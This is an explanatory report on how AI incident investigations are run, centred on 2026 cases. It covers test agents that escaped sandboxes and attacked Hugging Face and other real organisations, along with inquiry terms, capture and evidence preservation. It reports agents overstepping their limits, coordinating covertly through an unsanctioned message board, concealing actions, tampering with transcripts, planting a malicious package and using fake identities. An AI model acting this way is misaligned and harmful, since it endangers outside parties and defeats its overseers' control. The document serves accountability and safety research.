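# Investigating AI incidents: how inquiries are run, how their findings go out of date, and how interested parties shape them

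## What an AI incident investigation is, and the incidents that prompted the current ones

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or broke the limits set for it. An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into one such event. Investigators go through the records, question the staff involved, often run the system again, and try to establish what happened, why, and what should change. Other industries have long done this, and *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) credits much of aviation's safety record to analysing and archiving past accidents. The practice is newer in AI, and its most detailed examples date from the summer of 2026. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that models under test had taken hostile action on the internet against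 real organisations or people.

The systems in these cases were agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent runs a command, reads the result, picks the next command, and can continue like this for a day or longer without anyone stepping in. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's instructions, its reasoning, its actions and the results it saw. The reasoning is called the chain of thought, and the model writes it out before it acts or answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) likens it to thinking aloud. The chain of thought is useful to investigators, but they have to treat it with care because, as Anthropic warns, models do not always put everything they are thinking into it.

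A near miss is an event that could have caused harm of this kind but did not. An event can be both an incident and a near miss, as when an agent breaks its limits but nothing worse happens because a stranger notices.

Investigation differs from incident reporting, which means telling an authority or the public that something has happened, often before anyone knows the cause. Incident databases collect many such reports so that designers can see which failures recur. McGregor began work on the best known of them, the AI Incident Database, in 2018, and the events that interest him range from deepfake fraud to a camera system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate. These databases depend on what becomes public. Companies know the most about their own failures, but they have a reason not to write frank accounts of harm because, as McGregor points out, plaintiffs'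 lawyers hope to find such accounts.

In pre-release testing, a developer or an outside tester gives a model a fixed set of tasks and records what it can do or tends to do. An investigation starts after something has gone wrong, often something the tests did not predict. After its own incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not want.

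How deep an investigation should go is still unsettled. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises one proposal from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, how the agents' reasoning changed during the event, and whether separate copies of a model colluded. It then wants them to look for the cause, such as by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first inquiries to get the basic facts out sooner.

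### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability published that spring in a paper that the programmer Simon Willison dates to 11 May. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks, none of the company's models had produced a correct answer before the incident.

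OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no direct route to the internet. It ran them without the filters that its public products use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The two models involved in the intrusion were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls IM1 and METR calls HPIM. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in groups.

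The chronology starts two months before the break-in, during training rather than a hacking test. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach left a note on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The note read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. An internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened.

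On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who investigated worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the server down. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then started a rebuilt server, which wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

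By the next day the agents had got back on the internet through a different flaw and set up a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. According to OpenAI, they went from access to that one server to administrator-level access across several Hugging Face clusters in less than 13 hours.

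The intrusion was over by the end of 13 July, but its start date depends on what is counted. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet. Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 actions, the earliest at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most of those actions failed, though together they gave the agents a way in.

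The agents had by then run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process users' datasets, and had full control of at least one production machine. They had downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including material belonging to a related hacking benchmark. They also held working credentials for cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

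Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unidentified model, and mentions a report to law enforcement. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's own data was affected.

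Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials inside its research systems, in an alert logged at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents kept extending their control of an OpenAI research cluster through the afternoon, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. It had learned that its own agents were responsible a week after the intrusion ended, and it later said that some of the earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

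OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published theirs.

### What other organisations found

OpenAI's admission prompted other developers to check their own records. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth, in a set of runs the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

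All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner company, Irregular. In each, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 could not reach its target in the usual way, so it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to get into the company's database.

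In the second case, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth and earliest known case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case least. When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, these break-ins might well have stayed unknown.

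AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been testing seven models on a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. These counts are a poor measure of how often either model would misbehave, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

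That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident, which makes it the clearest near miss of the summer. The institute notes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

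The agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents got past a control meant to stop them, while Anthropic's used access that someone had left open. AISI had given its agents access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes. These differences change what an investigator has to explain. If a model defeated a control, the investigator has to examine both the control and the model, but if access was already open, the investigator has to ask why the model used it as it did and why nobody was watching closely enough to stop it.

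Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported the Google case in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own agent tests had found no agents hacking third parties. The next day, Axios concluded in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

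### Earlier incidents

There were earlier signs of trouble. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report drew on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to hide the fact in 25 of them, and in five the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. In the 44 incidents, no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

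The 44 incidents cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 were already public, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. That share probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes at least as much as how Claude behaves. METR adds that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Still, the collection shows that agents were overstepping their instructions, and sometimes covering it up, months before any agent was known to have broken into Hugging Face.

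### Obsolescence and capture

Investigations of AI incidents can fail because evidence is lost or the reasoning is poor. Their findings can also go out of date, or interested parties can shape them. Readers may not notice either problem, because the published findings can still look sound.

One problem is that findings go out of date. A finding can fit the system and evidence that investigators examined but stop being relevant because a new model has replaced the old one, more evidence has come in, or events have moved on. On 30 July Anthropic judged its first three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models treated the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that judgement on 9 September, after further experiments persuaded it that the models' reasoning was biased towards the convenient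 conclusion and that the models had acted recklessly. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed, and explains that it had wanted to disclose quickly.

The other risk is capture, the bending of an inquiry's scope, wording or use towards the interests of one party. That party may be a developer, a government, a campaign group or the investigators themselves. Capture can happen without anyone lying. When METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, whose agents had done the hacking, set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their text. METR also lists OpenAI's own investigation process as out of scope. METR stands by its conclusions, but OpenAI had a large say in which questions METR and Redwood would answer.

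## Setting the terms: who investigates, which questions, and what access

Before an investigation begins, the parties have to agree its terms of reference: the questions it will answer, the dates it will cover, the access the investigators will have and their right to publish. These terms are especially important in AI because the organisation under investigation usually holds most of the evidence, including the transcripts and the model, and employs the people who ran the test. Unless the law lets outsiders demand records, they see only what the organisation agrees to show them.

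### Who can investigate

A developer's own staff have the most access. When Anthropic studied its Claude incidents, its researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, examined the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) and searched the training data for the source of the bad reasoning. An outsider would need the company's help for nearly all of this. But staff answer to the company, and some of them may have built the test or trained the model that went wrong. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was too favorable to the models, as the company later accepted. Preparing for an outside investigation can help even before the outsider finds anything. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

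A company can also hire a security firm or a law firm, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, a security firm, after the Hugging Face break-in. A hired firm can work inside the client's systems and often has more forensic experience than the client, but the client pays it and gives it instructions.

The best-known example involving an autonomous system is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, they played a video of the accident but did not point out the dragging. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and left the technical cause to Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The lawyers interviewed 88 people. In their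 report, which Cruise published in January 2024, they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. So even when a paid firm harshly criticises its client's culture, its findings on the client's intent, where the legal danger lies, can be a poor basis for a final judgment.

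An invited nonprofit such as METR depends on the company for access. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. With that much money, it doesn't need a developer's free credits to survive, but a developer that dislikes one report can decline to invite it for the next. METR's investigators knew that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

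Government evaluators answer to ministers, and they can compare models from several developers. In this case, however, AISI was investigating its own test. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), AISI had turned off Anthropic's safety filters to measure the model's full ability. It therefore had to judge its own decisions, including the one to allow internet access, along with the model's conduct. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, calls the October findings a joint review, but Anthropic published a separate analysis of the incident on the same day. The separate analysis is useful because AISI had an incentive to blame the model, while Anthropic had an incentive to blame the test. Both criticised the model severely, and Anthropic's criticism is stronger evidence than AISI's. Their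 agreement does not settle whether AISI should have run the test that way.

The injured party sees little beyond its own servers. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the intruders' actions but couldn't tell whose model was behind them. Its records are still a valuable check on the developer's. For example, METR's transcripts show the agents losing access on 13 July, which is also when Hugging Face reports cutting them off. An inquiry by the injured party also depends on someone noticing the injury, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. Hugging Face may soon see incidents from the developer's side, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it among the organisations in early talks to become an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models.

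### The terms METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI

METR published its outline for outside investigations on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Because the dates are so close, we can compare what METR thought an investigation should cover with what it got.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. The plan was for two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited the team back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, which made six days in all.

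OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. METR's evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside its remit, so it could not confirm that no agent had gained such rights earlier. Within that period, almost all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

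The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate copies of a model collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

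The first six closely resemble questions in METR's July outline, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh is reasonable, because the ExploitGym paper estimates that roughly 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that an impossible task leads agents to look for ways to cheat. But the terms let METR examine how another party's benchmark had contributed to the incident and not how OpenAI's own training had. One researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. METR could report the remark but was not authorized to investigate it. Even an accurate account written under these terms can leave readers thinking more about the benchmark than about the training.

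OpenAI gave METR a copy of the agents' main message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts with the chains of thought intact. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. METR also asked to speak to researchers working on the incident, and talked to nine of them in some depth. It had little reason to interview the responders who had let the June run continue, because its seven questions did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

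METR could not run OpenAI's internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That may well have been the safe decision, but it ruled out replays, in which investigators rerun a model in a reconstruction of the incident, often with one detail changed, to test an explanation. Anthropic relied heavily on replays of its own models when it revised its view of the Claude incidents. Without replays, METR had to infer why the research model acted as it did from what it had written and done.

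METR took no fee but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. The amount was high mostly because there was so much text. There were over a thousand transcripts, too many for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI raised the team's processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR's main tool for reading the evidence was one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

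OpenAI also agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the engagement in broad outline, whatever else the company might redact. Readers can therefore see what METR did not investigate. The exclusions were:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
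- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, including whether the filters it had switched off would have stopped the attack;
- how far the security breach went, including the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- OpenAI's own investigation, and the remedies it planned.

OpenAI covered some of this ground in its own technical report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had no remit to check its claims. A three-week exercise has since narrowed one gap. One METR employee and one from Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October, but the exercise did not investigate how the safeguards had performed in July.

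### Criticism of the terms

The engagement drew sharp criticism online, much of it from people who admired the investigators' work. Some thought the team was far too small and the questions too narrow. They asked why no outsiders were examining the period when agents took administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, arguably the most alarming part of the story. One critic argued that METR should have withdrawn once it became clear that agents had been coordinating before the agreed dates, because it could not then investigate how that behaviour began. Others objected to the word "independent", arguing that a company that sets the scope, can remove text and decides whether to invite the same people again gets credit for outside scrutiny without accepting much of it. One cited the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, as the standard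 to aim for.

The complaints about time and evidence have good answers. OpenAI brought the team back twice. The second visit dealt with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, which METR had raised in its first private report. The third dealt with gaps METR had noted in its second report. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

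The extra time changed what METR understood. It had taken "PHASEONE", a term that appears throughout the agents' messages, for a stage in one of their projects. It learned only on the third visit that PHASEONE was an agent that had been organising much of the work. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have mistaken a central agent for a project stage. Being able to put the gaps in writing seems to have helped METR, since OpenAI responded by filling them.

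METR also argues that bringing outsiders in early is very valuable. OpenAI's investigation was still under way, and the researchers working on it could explain the records and fetch missing ones. If METR had waited for ideal terms, it would have lost that help, and the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the agents collaborated and tampered with their own transcripts. On balance, METR was probably right to accept the terms it was offered.

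The complaint about the questions still applies, because OpenAI expanded the data but kept the same seven questions and the same dates in scope. The investigation was independent in that outsiders read the evidence and drew their own conclusions, but OpenAI had decided what the evidence would be about.

### METR's agreements with Anthropic

By 9 September METR had a second agreement, to investigate the four Claude incidents. The terms, as Anthropic describes them, are more generous than OpenAI's. The investigation runs for eight weeks, whereas the OpenAI engagement began with two days. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should allow it to look for the wider patterns that the OpenAI terms excluded. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The two can agree to extend the work, so Anthropic could refuse, although it says it intends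 to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not cover who decides what METR may publish.

METR's report on these incidents does not seem to be out yet. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR published a large study of Anthropic that week, but it was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the probe into the hacking incidents. METR's list of updates as of 23 November does not include the Claude investigation either, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. Until the report comes out, nobody outside can judge what METR was able to do with the access promised in the September terms.

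On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement, under which METR assesses the company's risks from the inside. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

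Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. These exclusions are understandable in a general risk assessment, but the first two could matter a good deal after an incident. If an agent caused harm while working for a customer, the key transcript might be customer data. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and companies often bring in lawyers as soon as something goes wrong. A company that ran its internal inquiry through its lawyers could end up withholding much of it from outside investigators without meaning to hide anything.

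Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. The company plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow studies and need its approval to publish. METR has worked under similar restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and that they worked only from the company's internal report. They had begun under the older terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work. Such a clause does not always distort a report, but readers know it did no harm here only because the reviewers disclosed it and described what happened.

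The November study went almost the opposite way. Scripps News quotes METR as saying it had "unprecedented access to internal data", but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that this project began well before the October arrangement and is separate from it, so it does not test the newer terms. It does show that access and publication rights are separate things to negotiate.

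Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to care about the second as much as the first. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity and about outside evaluation in general. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims an auditor could check. A financial auditor's signature is meaningful because other accountants know roughly what lies behind it. A bare verdict on AI safety has no such backing, even from people who have seen everything, so readers need enough of the evidence to challenge the verdict.

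OpenAI followed with its own agreements on 16 November, with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo, for instance, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

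These agreements cover assessments of models and safeguards, where such a rule may do little damage because the assessors can run their own tests. It would do more damage in an incident investigation, because the only record of what a responder thought an alert meant, or why a manager let a run continue, may be that person's memory.

### A checklist for terms of reference

Some standards for these agreements now exist. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to take in independent evaluators, who would examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well as models. The questions below draw on that letter and the agreements above. Readers can ask them about any investigation, preferably before reading its findings.

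- Who chose the investigator? At both OpenAI and Anthropic the company did, which experts cited by CNA regard as a threat to independence. It is less of a worry if several organisations with different expertise take part and can publish their disagreements, as the Forum's letter recommends.
- What does the investigator stand to gain or lose? The letter rules out ownership or control by an AI company, other significant business with it, and any payment that depends on the findings. Free model use and the hope of a next invitation belong on the same list.
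- Who set the dates, and can the investigators move them if the evidence points further back?
- Which questions did the company add, and which did it decline? This is much easier to answer when the investigators have published their preferred questions beforehand.
- Can they search the records themselves? If they can only make requests, they have to know what to ask for.
- Can they run the model that misbehaved? If nobody can, the report should treat its explanation of the model's behaviour as provisional.
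- Can they talk to staff in private, and use what they hear? The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR had proposed private interviews as a standard term.
- Who can delay or block publication? A right to publish is worth less without a date attached, because a company can let a report go stale while it reviews the text.
- Who decides when the work is finished? Investigators who find something unexpected in the last week need a way to stay.
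- Are the terms themselves public? NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes a METR commitment to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work at Anthropic openly. If a report leaves these out, a reader has no way to tell a question that the investigators answered with "no" from one that they were never allowed to ask.

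## Securing and checking the evidence

Once the parties have agreed terms, the investigators need records, which the people responding to an AI incident can easily destroy by accident. Responders want to stop the agents, and the quickest ways are to wipe machines, delete accounts and shut down the model. Investigators also need to check the surviving records, because they may cover only a small part of what happened and the agents may have altered them.

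### What to keep, and how it gets lost

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the evidence into three categories. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's instructions, the pages and tool results it read, its chain of thought and its actions. System documentation and access covers the exact version of the model, its settings, a record of how the developer changed it and, in serious cases, a way to run the same version again. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, how it got access to them, and their state before, during and after use.

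They wrote with commercial products in mind, but the categories fit the 2026 incidents fairly well. For instance, the message board at OpenAI was part of the state of a tool, the package server, and no single agent's transcript contained all of it. The table lists the main records in these categories, plus the logs of the surrounding network. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

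| Record | What it helps to establish | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with the chain of thought | What the agent did and the reasons it wrote down | Container resets, runs that stop recording early, routine deletion, tampering |
| System and network logs | Which commands really ran and what left the network | Wiped or rebuilt machines, agents with administrator rights |
| Instructions and settings | Which limits the agent had, and whether it broke them | Later edits to the test, with no copy of the version used |
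| State of shared tools | What agents left for one another | Restarting or rebuilding the tool |
| Model weights | Whether the behaviour recurs in a replay | Deletion, or a lock-down that outlasts the inquiry |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Routine deletion, or terms that exclude them |

Complete logs contain personal data, so Ezell and colleagues do not want developers to keep them forever. They propose a default retention period, which the developer would extend once an incident needs investigating, and longer periods for agents in riskier jobs. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely, which may make a full investigation impossible.

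Thirty days is short for this purpose. OpenAI traced the first message between its agents to 12 May but did not connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, 69 days later. Those were internal runs, so rules on customer data did not apply, but if an incident involving a customer's agent took as long to discover, the logs could easily have been deleted by then.

Cleaning up after a first alarm can also destroy evidence. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a new package server, and METR, relying on OpenAI's account, reports that the switch erased every message on the old board. OpenAI adds that its responders had preserved the old server's storage the day before. Both statements can be true if the live board disappeared but a copy of the disk survived, which would explain how OpenAI could later date messages on the old server to the minute. But METR saw only one transcript from before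 6 July and no board messages from the ten days before the switch, so it had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps in the incident happened in those days.

Responders did better with the second board. On 20 July, OpenAI took the copy of the main board that METR later worked from. The same day, responders disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages. In the same clean-up, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised. OpenAI says it preserved the files that agents had stored on an outside account, but does not mention copying the machines before wiping them.

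Leaving everything in place would have been worse. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. So responders need to copy the storage somewhere no agent can reach, and then clean up.

Some evidence is lost while the agents are still running. Each agent runs its commands in a container, a workspace inside its sandbox. When a container resets, it and the agent's memory return to an earlier state, and the transcript of everything since that point disappears. Messages the agent posted in that time stay on the board, and one agent noted in its chain of thought that it could not remember sending some of its messages. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts end too early. METR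 found a message that one agent had apparently written two hours after its transcript ended.

Restricting access to a model preserves it but can still keep it out of an inquiry, as METR found. By 23 July OpenAI had stopped its work with the whole family of research models and restricted access to their weights, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. It moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. Unlike data on a wiped disk, a model stored this way can be restored, so OpenAI could still let investigators run this one in a sealed environment.

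Training records survived better. OpenAI searched millions of chains of thought from past training and test runs for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Only OpenAI has examined that evidence.

### Measuring what is missing

In the July outline that The Decoder summarised, METR asks for complete transcripts, or for the environments needed to reconstruct an incident. For its first two visits to OpenAI, it had only the selection of about 285 transcripts. To find out how much that selection left out, METR compared it with a copy of the message board. The copy contained the messages but did not reliably identify who had written them. The transcripts showed agents writing messages, but only the agents whose transcripts OpenAI had supplied. If METR drew messages at random from the board and looked for each author among the transcripts, it could use the share of messages whose authors it found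 to estimate how much of the activity the transcripts covered.

METR drew 100 messages, leaving out fragments of files, and judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It traced three of them to an author. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages and narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of those to an author and, allowing for matches the search had missed, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

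On the third visit, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to search. It drew a new sample of 100 messages, this time not limited to the attack, and identified the agent behind 99 of them. For 93 of them, it also found the exact action in which the agent wrote the message.

A small sample can mislead by luck, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The Wilson interval suits small samples and shares close to 0 or 100%. If *k* of *n* messages have a known author, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

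(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 of 15, that comes to (0.328 ± 0.240)/1.256, or about 7% to 45%. The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit above 100% for 99 of 100.

| Check | Messages traced | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first search, 285 transcripts | 3 of 15 | 7% to 45% |
| OpenAI's closer search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 20% to 64% |
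| OpenAI's larger replication | 25% of about 300 | 20% to 30% |
| METR's final check, author identified | 99 of 100 | 95% to 99.8% |
| METR's final check, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

Even the first, tiny sample was good evidence that METR lacked most of the relevant activity, because the interval's upper limit for the share METR had was below half. But the interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for matches that a poor search missed. OpenAI doubled the number of matches by searching the same messages more thoroughly.

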